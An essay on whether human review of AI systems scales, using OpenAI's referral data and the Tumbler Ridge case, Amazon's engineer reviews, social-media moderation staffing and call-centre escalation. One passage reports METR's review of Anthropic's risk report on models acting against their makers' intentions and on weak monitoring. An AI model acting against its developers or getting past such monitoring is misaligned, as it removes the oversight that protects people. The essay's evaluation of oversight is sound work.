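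OpenAI does not require human approval for every action. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. It makes sense to save reviewers' time for actions that can't be undone, such as telling a user's mother that her son may be suicidal, because a user whose chat is ended by mistake can start a new one.

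### What OpenAI's published figures can show

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, covering 126,226 pieces of content, to the CyberTipline from January to June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child exploitation. That is about 700 reports from OpenAI a day. Spending five minutes on each would have occupied 14 human reviewers.

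The figure shows that OpenAI can move a large number of cases from detection to an outside body, but it is weak evidence about human capacity. Fingerprint matching can recognise a known image without anyone opening it, and OpenAI does not say how many reports a person checked, so we cannot conclude that 14 people, or any people, did this.

The same page lists 794 government requests for user data in those six months, 28 of them emergencies. OpenAI says it carefully evaluates all such requests. Few people would doubt that a large company can review every request when there are so few.

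The European figures should be more useful, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to report on its human moderators and on users' complaints. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives no totals for either, and the data are in accompanying spreadsheets. The letter explains how OpenAI compiles the data, and some of the conventions could easily mislead someone checking a claim about capacity.

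OpenAI calculates the waiting time for a broad category of harm by taking the median for each subcategory and then the median of those medians, without weighting them by volume. A category might have one subcategory of 10,000 reports with a median of 40 hours, and two subcategories of five reports each with a median of one hour. The published figure would then be one hour, even though about half of the reports took 40 hours or longer. The subcategory figures are the ones to use.

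OpenAI counts each action separately, so removing content and closing the account that posted it count as two actions. It also records some warnings as suspensions. Dividing the number of actions by the number of moderators will therefore tend to overstate how many cases each moderator handles. The data ends in December 2025, before Trusted Contact began.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the town's secondary school and shot herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

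O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February with the company's version of events. In June 2025 OpenAI's software detected the account and sent it to human review. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

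Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then passed it to the police.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. The company will now consider a referral even if a user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. She promised better detection of returning users, a direct contact for Canadian police, and periodic checks on the thresholds in the detection software.

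The failures on record, then, are a referral threshold that was too high and a second account that the software missed. Neither was a case of too few people reviewing too many conversations. According to *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, about a dozen employees discussed the posts and some urged senior managers to call the police, but management declined. An overwhelmed review team would be unlikely to give one account that much attention.

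O'Leary's letter omits this disagreement. The apology that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent to the town in April also omitted it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

#### Could capacity have mattered anyway?

A shortage of reviewers could have influenced the threshold OpenAI set in 2025 without the public account revealing it. A company with too few reviewers can shorten its queue by raising the bar for what counts as serious, and its records will then show a decision about thresholds and no backlog. To find out whether this happened, someone would need the documents in which OpenAI set the threshold, and would look for any mention of how many extra cases a lower one would create.

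The second account raises a similar problem. If its messages triggered flags that nobody opened, a shortage of reviewers contributed. If they triggered none, the detection software was at fault and more reviewers would not have helped. A log of the account's flags and when staff opened them would settle this.

OpenAI may have loosened its referral criteria before the shooting, since O'Leary described the changes to the process as the work of "the past several months". If staff had then rechecked the accounts they had banned for violence under the old rules, this account would have qualified for referral. Rechecking takes reviewers' time, and a company might well decide against it for that reason. Whether OpenAI considered it is not public.

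Referral numbers give a rough check on whether the threshold was really about staffing. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. If each took an investigator ten hours, the quarter's referrals would have kept about five people busy. If reviewers also read a thousand flagged conversations for every one they referred, at five minutes each, that would take another 43 people. Both workloads are guesses, but they suggest that the referral stage itself needs few staff. Ten times as many referrals would need about 50 investigators, which a company of OpenAI's size could afford.

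Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter, no breakdown by country, and no count of arrests or charges. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the looser criteria changed the number of referrals. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to particular statistics.

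There are good reasons for a high threshold besides cost. A lower one will save more people, but it will also lead to more people being jailed for words they would never have acted on. One of the cases OpenAI linked to as evidence of success is the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his young son and attacking the police. The authorities held him for 54 days. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI supplied only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. It is unclear from Rijo's account which of the two outcomes the referral produced.

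Lawsuits may reveal more. British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026. The province alleges that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and that the company's leadership refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested the allegation. Thirty suits from witnesses had been announced earlier that month, in addition to seven from victims' families. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that Premier David Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation. Mediation usually keeps documents private, so its failure may make disclosure more likely.

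OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. That may be right for evidence about the shooting, but OpenAI presumably has the evidence about queues, thresholds and the June 2025 decision. The company has also refused to give the province the chats, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was.

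### Amazon's senior engineers

Amazon's conduct seems to contradict its public argument. Its retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026, and for six hours customers could not check out or open their accounts. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" connected with AI-assisted software changes, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools. It said an engineer in that incident had followed bad advice that an AI agent drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon then added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

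Three months later, Brandwine gave his interview about approval fatigue. Wharton's article treats the March decision as putting humans back in the loop, so Amazon appears to have adopted a practice that one of its own executives later dismissed.

The two positions are mostly compatible. A senior engineer reviewing a code change can read all of it, run tests and ask the author what it is for, while the website keeps running. Brandwine was describing a person who faces one prompt after another. Someone can reasonably think that the first arrangement works and the second does not. But if Amazon's reviews hold up a change until a senior engineer agrees, they are an approval gate. The company can therefore claim that approval gates work at a volume skilled people can handle, but it cannot use Brandwine's argument to claim that they never work.

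That volume may grow. Suppose a senior engineer spends two hours a day on reviews and each takes 20 minutes. That allows six reviews a day, so if twenty developers each submit three AI-assisted changes a day, they need ten senior engineers to review them. As AI contributes to more of the code, nearly all changes become AI-assisted, and Amazon would have to shorten the reviews, let a queue build up or review only the risky changes. If it shortened the reviews, Brandwine's prediction would start to apply to Amazon's own engineers.

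The March incident also gives him some support. The agent's advice went through a person before it affected the website, and that person didn't stop the mistake. A second engineer reading the code might not have caught it, since Amazon said the code was not the root cause. The useful evidence would be how many changes senior engineers sent back, whether outages became rarer, and whether Amazon still required the reviews in June.

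### Records to request

Most of the evidence that would settle these questions is private, and seeing it can change an outsider's conclusions. In October 2026, METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the company's internal version. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

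Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it. The following month, METR carried out a larger study under different terms. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds.

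An outside assessor could examine a review team on similar terms. It should be easier, because queue times and staff numbers contain little that a competitor could copy. The assessor should ask for these records:

- Case volumes for each week and type of harm, counted in cases and not messages. They should include the number of flags that nobody opened.
- Queue times, from the flag to the moment a person first opens the case. The slowest 5% matter as much as the median, because a dangerous case may be among them.
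- Reviewer numbers by language and shift. A team that looks large in total may have nobody on duty at night who reads Portuguese.
- Decision times, meaning the minutes a reviewer spends on each case. If these fall whenever the queue grows, reviewers are probably rushing.
- Reversal rates, with separate figures for appeals, second reviewers and managers. At OpenAI, the last of these would show how often leadership rejects a recommendation to call the police.
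- Threshold changes, with their dates and the reasons that staff wrote down at the time. A higher threshold introduced during a backlog deserves suspicion.
- Rejected budget requests. If the head of a review team asked for forty more people and the company refused, it had a way to expand human review and chose not to pay for it. If the team received everything it asked for and still fell behind, the claim that review cannot scale becomes much more believable.

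A firm that lacks some of these records can start keeping them now. Three months of data would usually be enough to replace the guesses in the staffing formula with the firm's own numbers.

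## Comparing with content moderation

Social media companies made a similar argument years ago, saying there was too much material for people to review, and then hired thousands of reviewers. The EU's Digital Services Act now makes the largest platforms publish figures on removals, appeals and moderators every six months, so outsiders can check more of the platforms' claims.

### How large platforms moderate

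Facebook is a good example because Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes the moderation process in some detail. Software makes the first pass in three ways. Rate limits stop accounts from posting as fast as a bot. Matching software recognises copies of text, images and videos that Meta has already found to break its rules. AI models judge new posts and leave them alone, show them to fewer people, remove them or send them to a person.

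Software also ranks posts awaiting human review by severity, how fast they are spreading, and how likely they are to break a rule. Many reviewers work for contractors such as Accenture. Specialists handle subjects like child safety and terrorism. Users can appeal when Meta removes their post or rejects their report, and some can then go to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear disputes.

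In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU, 81% of them automatically. People were involved in the other 4.5 million removals. Software made 99% of the spam removals but only 15% of those for bullying and 11% of those for violence and incitement, categories where a lot depends on context.

Users and organisations also sent Facebook about 654,000 legal notices in those six months, or about 3,600 a day, reporting content they thought was illegal. Meta says that people reviewed all of them except duplicates, which got the same decision as the original. The median time to act was 9.2 hours.

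### "Impossible", and then 15,000 reviewers

In February 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in an open letter that it was impossible to review the billions of posts, comments and messages people sent every day, so Facebook reviewed what users reported. Over the next few months, several people broadcast killings and suicides on Facebook. In May he announced that the company would add 3,000 reviewers to the 4,500 it already had, and by 2020 it had about 15,000.

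YouTube's owner, Google, made a similar promise in December 2017, after advertisers objected to videos that exploited children. By 2019, according to YouTube, more than 10,000 people across Google were detecting, reviewing and removing content that broke its rules.

Zuckerberg was right that nobody could review everything, and that is still true. But that was little evidence that Facebook had enough reviewers, and within three years the company had more than tripled their number. An AI company that says people cannot read every chat should be asked what it could do with three times as many reviewers.

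### Spring 2020

In March 2020, the pandemic created something close to an experiment. YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home and relied more on software.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* explains that the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, or let software remove more videos unchecked and accept more mistakes. It chose the software. Removals rose from 5.6 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, as MyJoyOnline reported, and YouTube reinstated half of the appealed videos, up from a quarter.

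Users appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters, but reinstatements rose from about 41,000 to 163,000, or from 0.7% to 1.4% of removals. A removal in the second quarter was therefore about twice as likely to be a mistake that YouTube later corrected.

Human review can't be credited with the whole difference, because while YouTube had fewer reviewers, it also deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. With its old thresholds, the software would probably have made fewer mistakes. But YouTube also mostly stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can cost users their channel, for removals that nobody had reviewed. Users then had less reason to appeal, so the figures may miss some mistakes.

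YouTube also said that its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by software every quarter. Even two million would be more than a third of the number it removed in early 2020. This is more direct evidence of what reviewers contribute, because it counts flags that people examined and rejected.

The loss of reviewers at Facebook led mainly to fewer removals. Rosen (2020) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-injury and posts that exploited children. The table combines figures from that report, Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* and, for the third quarter, Rosen's (2020) *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

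| Posts acted on in 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram, child nudity and exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook, child nudity and exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Facebook, hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

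The amount of self-harm content Instagram acted on fell by 79% and then recovered as reviewers returned. The recovery makes it more likely that the missing reviewers caused the fall. The drop was also too large to be ordinary variation, since Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gives similar totals for the last two quarters of 2019, about 846,000 and 897,000.

Other figures are harder to explain this way. The number of self-harm posts that Facebook itself acted on fell from 5 million in late 2019 to 1.7 million in early 2020, and then to 911,000. Most of that fall came in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at work until March, so something other than their absence must have caused much of it. Facebook later revised some of its 2020 self-harm figures, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*. Rosen also credited better software with part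 of the recovery in the third quarter.

The counts don't show how many people saw the posts that Facebook missed. Facebook estimated that self-harm content made up less than 0.05% of views, but that estimate is too coarse to reveal a change. A fall of a million removals also doesn't mean that reviewers made a million fewer decisions. When a reviewer identifies a harmful image, matching software can remove thousands of copies, so losing one reviewer can reduce removals by far more than that person could have made by hand.

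Software seems to have worked much better on hate speech. Facebook more than doubled its removals, largely because it had improved detection in several languages. But users could hardly appeal during those months, so the company lost one of its main ways to measure how many removals were wrong. Gizmodo noted that Facebook restored 533,000 posts it had removed under its terrorism rules, even though it processed no appeals of those removals.

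Losing reviewers can therefore do damage in two ways. If the company lets software act alone, the software removes more posts that are harmless, as happened at YouTube. If the company waits for people to review posts, more of the harmful posts may stay up, as probably happened on Instagram. YouTube brought human moderators back later that year after its software proved "over-zealous", as YouGov reported, citing the *Financial Times*.

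### What the European reports show

Users appealed about 2.25 million of Facebook's post removals in the first half of 2025, and Meta restored 786,034 posts, or 35%. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users across all platforms had appealed 165 million decisions since the law took effect and won 30% of the time. People who think they have a good case are more likely to appeal, so it doesn't follow that 30% of all removals are wrong.

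Reviewing appeals is a manageable amount of work. At five minutes per appeal and 30 productive hours a week, about 240 people could have reviewed Facebook's 2.25 million appeals. Including the 3.8 million appeals against closed accounts, the work would have taken about 650 people. Platforms may not legally leave these decisions to software alone, but Meta does not say how long a person spends on each. The median appeal across Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours from start to finish.

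Facebook's appeal success rates also hint at where software does badly. Software made 94% of the removals for nudity, and Meta reversed 55% of those that users appealed. For violence and incitement, where people made most of the removals, it reversed 16%. The pattern is not consistent, though, because software made nearly all the spam removals and only 27% of those appeals succeeded.

Meta also publishes an overturn rate, the share of automated actions that it later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. For posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, so it was higher than the overall rate in every language. This is probably because the overall rate includes more than a hundred million closed accounts, most of which nobody contests. A buyer or regulator who saw only the 4.1% would think the software was much better at judging posts than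 it is.

The EU also requires platforms to report how accurate their software is, and since July 2025 they have had to use a standard format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the results for the second half of that year. The first row of the table comes from *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026), a Danish review of the same reports.

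| July–December 2025 | Facebook | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish-speaking moderators | 25, shared with Instagram | 11 | 24 |
| Flagged content that really broke a rule | 96% | 97.6% | 86% |
| Rule-breaking content that software missed | 48% | 6% | 99.85% |

Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100%, even though its software missed almost half of the bad posts. Suppose 1,000 out of a million posts break the rules. Software with Facebook's error rates would catch 520 of them, miss 480 and wrongly flag about 22 harmless posts. It would classify about 99.95% of the million posts correctly, because nearly all of them are harmless. An AI firm can report an impressive accuracy for the same reason, so the miss rate and false-alarm rate are the numbers to ask for.

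YouTube presumably calculates its miss rate in some unusual way. The company took about 30 million actions on its own initiative in those six months. If software took all of them while missing 99.85% of bad content, Europeans must have posted well over ten billion rule-breaking items, which is hardly plausible.

Even the reported share of automated decisions differs between sources. Meta's reports describe extensive automation, but Trujillo and colleagues found that Meta had marked no decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database. They advise caution when comparing platforms, and the same caution applies to using these figures against an AI company.

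Platforms do have too few reviewers for small languages. None of the eight platforms in the Danish review has moderators for all 24 official EU languages, and LinkedIn, X and Pinterest have no Danish-speaking moderators. TikTok had 27 in 2023 and now has 11, enough to keep two on duty around the clock if they did no other work. But Snapchat went from 15 to 56 in the same period, so Danish speakers were available to a company that wanted them.

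### TikTok's decisions per moderator

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region.

Software made most of the removals. People were involved in about 6.1 million, which is 1,640 per moderator in six months, or 13 per working day. Dividing all removals by the number of moderators gives 27,800 each, or 214 per working day, which misleadingly makes human review sound hopeless.

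Assuming 30 productive hours a week, dividing moderators' time by those removals gives 28 minutes per removal. That is longer than anyone needs to judge a typical short video, because moderators also review many videos that they leave up, handle appeals and label examples to train the software. A proper measure of their workload would count everything they looked at, not just the removals.

The same data can test a more ambitious proposal, in which a person would check each of the roughly 98 million automated removals. At 30 seconds each, the job would take 816,000 hours and require about 1,050 extra moderators. TikTok had 6,354 moderators in the EU in early 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). It has cut about 2,600 since then, more than twice as many as the job would need.

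Those checks might not be worth paying for. TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 had proved correct, according to Social Media Today. At that rate, the 98 million removals would include about 2.3 million mistakes. If reviewers were paid $40 an hour for 40 hours a week, checking every removal would cost $43 million every six months, or about $19 for each mistake, even if they caught every one. Appeals are cheaper because users point out the likely mistakes, but they don't help users who don't appeal. TikTok clearly could check every removal, but it can reasonably say that doing so is poor value.

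### Meta's replacement of reviewers with AI

Meta's plans go further than TikTok's cuts. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and it cut back its automated moderation worldwide. Zuckerberg acknowledged that these changes would let more harmful content appear. In March 2026 the company announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and more on AI over the next few years. The newer tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

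Meta's reasons were mostly about which tasks suit software. Its announcement, quoted by RTÉ, gave the examples of "repetitive reviews of graphic content" and areas like drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing tactics. People would still review some content, and Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* reported that they would "play a key role" in important decisions. Sparing people from looking at graphic images all day is a good reason to automate, even if human review could scale.

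By June the plan looked more drastic. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* summarised a *Financial Times* report that AI would replace more than 90% of content review staff for certain types of content by the end of the year. Because the figure covers only certain types of content, it leaves open what share of all reviewers would go. The plan could save billions, according to one news headline listed in *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The entry classed the plan as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm.

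Social Media Today found that Meta cut its moderators for the EU by 23%, from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in its next report. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (WYSU, 2025) reports that the company has also said it will automate many of the privacy and safety reviews it does before launching new features. Those reviews are separate from content moderation, so fewer of them would not mean fewer people checking posts.

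There is little public evidence yet on how well the replacement works. Briefly's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* reports that, in early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams. That is promising, but software can find more violations by flagging more content, so a fair comparison also needs the false-alarm rates of both. The result also covers only one kind of content, and probably not the hardest.

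Meta reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of what people posted on Facebook and Instagram. The percentage is small because it is a share of all content, which is hundreds of billions of items a quarter. If there were 200 billion, a rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 200 million wrongful removals. The share of removals that were mistaken would measure the quality of the decisions much better.

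Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, by having people label a sample. This should be the best way to see whether replacing reviewers does harm, but the estimate is sensitive to who does the labelling. The figure for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. Meta now plans to use AI for these measurements too. If similar AI both removes posts and measures what is left, it could miss the same posts both times, and the prevalence estimate would be too low to reveal the problem. Meta could guard against this by having people label part of the sample separately and publishing both results.

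Policy changes make the effect of the staff cuts even harder to isolate. The Danish review cites an analysis of EU data by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta reduced moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. Most of the staff cuts came later. A further fall in removals during 2026 could come from the new software, looser rules or people posting less.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

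Platforms get a lot of free help from their users. Somebody who sees a threat on Facebook can report it, and a moderator can start from there. A chat with an AI system usually has only one human in it, and that person may be planning a crime or may be too unwell to notice anything wrong. An AI company therefore depends much more on its own software to find the conversations that need review.

Platforms can also review fast-spreading posts first. Few people see a private chat, so an AI company has to rank chats by severity and likelihood alone. Matching software is also less useful for chats, because people repost the same video thousands of times but rarely have the same conversation twice. A human decision about a chat mostly settles that one chat, although it can also help train the software. For these reasons, AI companies would probably get less out of each reviewer than Facebook does.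 Reading private chats also intrudes more on users than reading what they posted for others to see.

Taking down a post late still limits the damage because people stop seeing it, but reviewing an AI agent's action after it has deleted a database is much less useful. The success of moderation after publication is therefore weak evidence for approval gates, which review actions before they happen.

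Content moderation has also harmed reviewers. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Low-paid Kenyan workers did a similar job to help make ChatGPT less toxic. Meta now requires its contractors to provide psychological support. A company that cites the size of these workforces as proof that review is affordable should calculate the cost using decent wages. Paying Meta's 5,900 EU moderators $40 an hour would cost about $490 million a year, or 0.3% of the company's 2024 revenue.

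Having thousands of reviewers did not guarantee good decisions either. Independent dispute bodies in the EU overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, though these were cases that users cared enough about to pursue. Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts to Facebook that they believed broke its hate speech rules, and Facebook's moderators removed about half. Their experiment was published in January 2020, before the pandemic sent moderators home.

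## Comparing with call centres

Call centres have long dealt with most of the problems that AI firms now describe. Large ones handle huge numbers of calls while customers wait and managers keep trying to cut costs. They forecast demand, use tools like Erlang's formula to set staffing, and pass hard cases to people who know more.

Some people also claim that human oversight can't scale in customer service itself. Sushi Kumar runs Cyara, which sells software for testing customer service systems. He told Roche (2026), in *Human Oversight Can No Longer Protect Customers From AI Hallucinations*, that a single agent could not review a million conversations a day. That is true, but any company would split the work among many people.

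Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, had about 38,000 customer service workers in 2024, who handled up to a million chats a day during big promotions, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The average chat ran to about 200 words and took four minutes of a worker's active attention. If reading and judging a finished chat takes two minutes, checking every chat would take half as much labour as conducting them did. At a million chats a day, that would require about 7,800 reviewers, each working 30 productive hours a week. Few firms would want to do this, but a firm that replaced its agents with a chatbot could have people read every conversation and still save half its old labour costs, minus the cost of the AI.

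### How calls move upward

At Taobao, a simple chatbot sorted customers by type of problem, and workers then followed decision trees for common problems. Other centres send callers to specialists, and software can do the sorting. Commonwealth Bank of Australia has a voice bot that asks callers what they need and passes them to the right team when necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. A caller who is unhappy with an agent can usually ask for a supervisor.

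This is affordable because most cases stop at the first level. The US General Services Administration advises contact centres to resolve 90% of inquiries at first contact (GSA, 2019). San Francisco's *311 call center metrics* reports how many calls the city's information line answers and transfers each month. An AI company could publish the same figures for its chatbot.

Supervisors also check quality by listening to a small share of calls. People in the industry often put the share at 1% to 3%, but little good evidence supports that figure, so it is better to ask a firm for its own. The share may be even lower for AI customer service. Jackie Swanson of Gartner Consulting told Roche that chatbots' invented answers go largely unreviewed.

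Regulators can check the quality of call centres from outside. CMS runs Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, and makes test calls to the private insurers that offer Medicare plans. The *CMS Call Center Monitoring Study* (2026), a guide from LanguageLine Solutions, which sells interpreting services, explains the procedure. Between February and early June, callers ask three questions about the plan, in six languages. CMS takes the questions from its own publications and the plan's documents, so it knows the right answers.

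### Waiting times set by law

Medicare insurers must answer 80% of calls within 30 seconds, keep average hold time to two minutes and disconnect no more than 5% of calls, according to Amplifon, which administers hearing benefits. They must also make an interpreter available within eight minutes for 80% of calls that need one, according to a US court opinion published by FindLaw.

Insurers seem to manage this. By its own figures, Amplifon answered 86% of calls within 30 seconds in the first ten months of 2024. Better evidence came in November 2025, when CMS proposed to stop using interpreter availability in insurers' star ratings, partly because performance was already high. CMS also noted that it made few test calls, so one failure could change a rating. An insurer must pass every valid test call to earn five stars on that measure.

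Money helps explain the good performance. Plans with at least four stars overall get a 5% bonus, and these bonuses totalled about $12.7 billion in 2025. CMS can also take compliance action. Under 2019 guidance from HHS, the US health department, CMS did so when the average hold exceeded two minutes, or when scores for interpreters or accurate answers fell below 75%. An insurer could therefore get nearly a quarter of the test questions wrong without triggering action.

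Spain has gone further by giving customers a right to reach a person. Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) covers large companies and essential services like electricity, water and transport, although banks and telecoms companies mainly follow rules for their own sectors. A firm may not rely on machines alone, and a customer can ask for a human at any point when talking to a bot. The firm must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes "on average". A dissatisfied customer can then ask for a supervisor, who must take over during the same call, or get in touch the same working day if that would take more than three minutes. Firms have five days to answer billing disputes and fifteen working days to settle most other complaints.

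The words "on average" weaken the three-minute rule. Suppose 80 of 95 customers wait one minute and the other 15 wait twelve. The average is 2.7 minutes, so the firm could argue that it complied.

Firms covered by the full law must pay for and publish a yearly outside audit, and must prove that they complied. Penalties come from Spain's general consumer law, and authorities will consider repeat offences and whether the firm remedied the harm. Cuatrecasas' *Publicación de la Ley de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* (2025) dates the law's publication to 27 December 2025. Firms have twelve months to adapt, so there is no compliance data yet.

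A large centre needs few extra staff to meet a three-minute target. If 600 calls arrive an hour and each takes six minutes, agents have 60 hours of work every hour. By Erlang's formula, 62 agents on duty would keep the average wait to just over two minutes, and 67 would answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds.

### What happened when AI replaced agents

The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company, which said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). The assistant held 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total (CX Dive), leaving more than a million for human agents.

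In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began hiring freelance agents, and Siemiatkowski promised customers that "there will be always a human if you want" (Maginative, *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*).

The AI was still handling two-thirds of inquiries, even though many people concluded that it had failed. Klarna also told CX Dive that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since the launch. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna said the AI was doing the work of more than 850 agents. These figures all come from Klarna, which has an incentive to present them favourably. They suggest that automation kept working for most chats and that Klarna had spent too little on the rest.

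Commonwealth Bank reversed itself more clearly. It launched a voice bot in June 2025 and announced in July that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. It withdrew the cuts in August. It admitted to Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Calls had risen, and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

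Applying the staffing formula in July would have raised doubts. With 30 productive hours a week each, 45 agents have 1,350 hours, and 2,000 calls would fill that time only if each lasted about 40 minutes. At six minutes a call, the bank would have saved the work of about seven people. The bot might also have shortened the remaining calls, but the bank would have needed to show that. The bank had about 2,400 contact centre staff, so the episode is also weak evidence of how much of their work AI could do.

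#### Alibaba's experiment

Wang and colleagues have much better evidence from an experiment on Taobao in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI system that dealt with standard problems, while 345 others worked without it. Both groups handled the harder chats themselves. Because supervisors could not watch everything, software also monitored the AI's chats and alerted them when one was going badly.

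Overall, chats became 3.2% shorter with no significant change in quality. Workers with the AI got slightly better ratings on the chats they handled themselves, apparently because they could give them more attention. But the AI passed most of its own chats to a person. The table compares its 11,069 chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

| How the chat ended | Share of AI chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
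|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | no clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Software passed it on as too hard | 44% | 19% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Software passed it on because the customer was upset | 9% | 41% longer | up 6 points | 0.93 lower |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | 10% longer | down 3 points (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |

Workers could rescue a chat when the problem was too hard for the AI, though this took some time, but they often couldn't when the customer was already upset. With upset customers, they replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues think this is because the software alerted them late, when the conversation already looked hopeless. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative usually did so earlier and got better results.

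Part of the gap may instead come from how the chats were selected. The software chose these chats because the customer was angry, while the comparison chats probably included many calm customers. Matching on other characteristics may not remove that difference. Still, a firm that passes angry customers to a person only as a last resort will probably get poor results, which it shouldn't cite as proof that human intervention fails.

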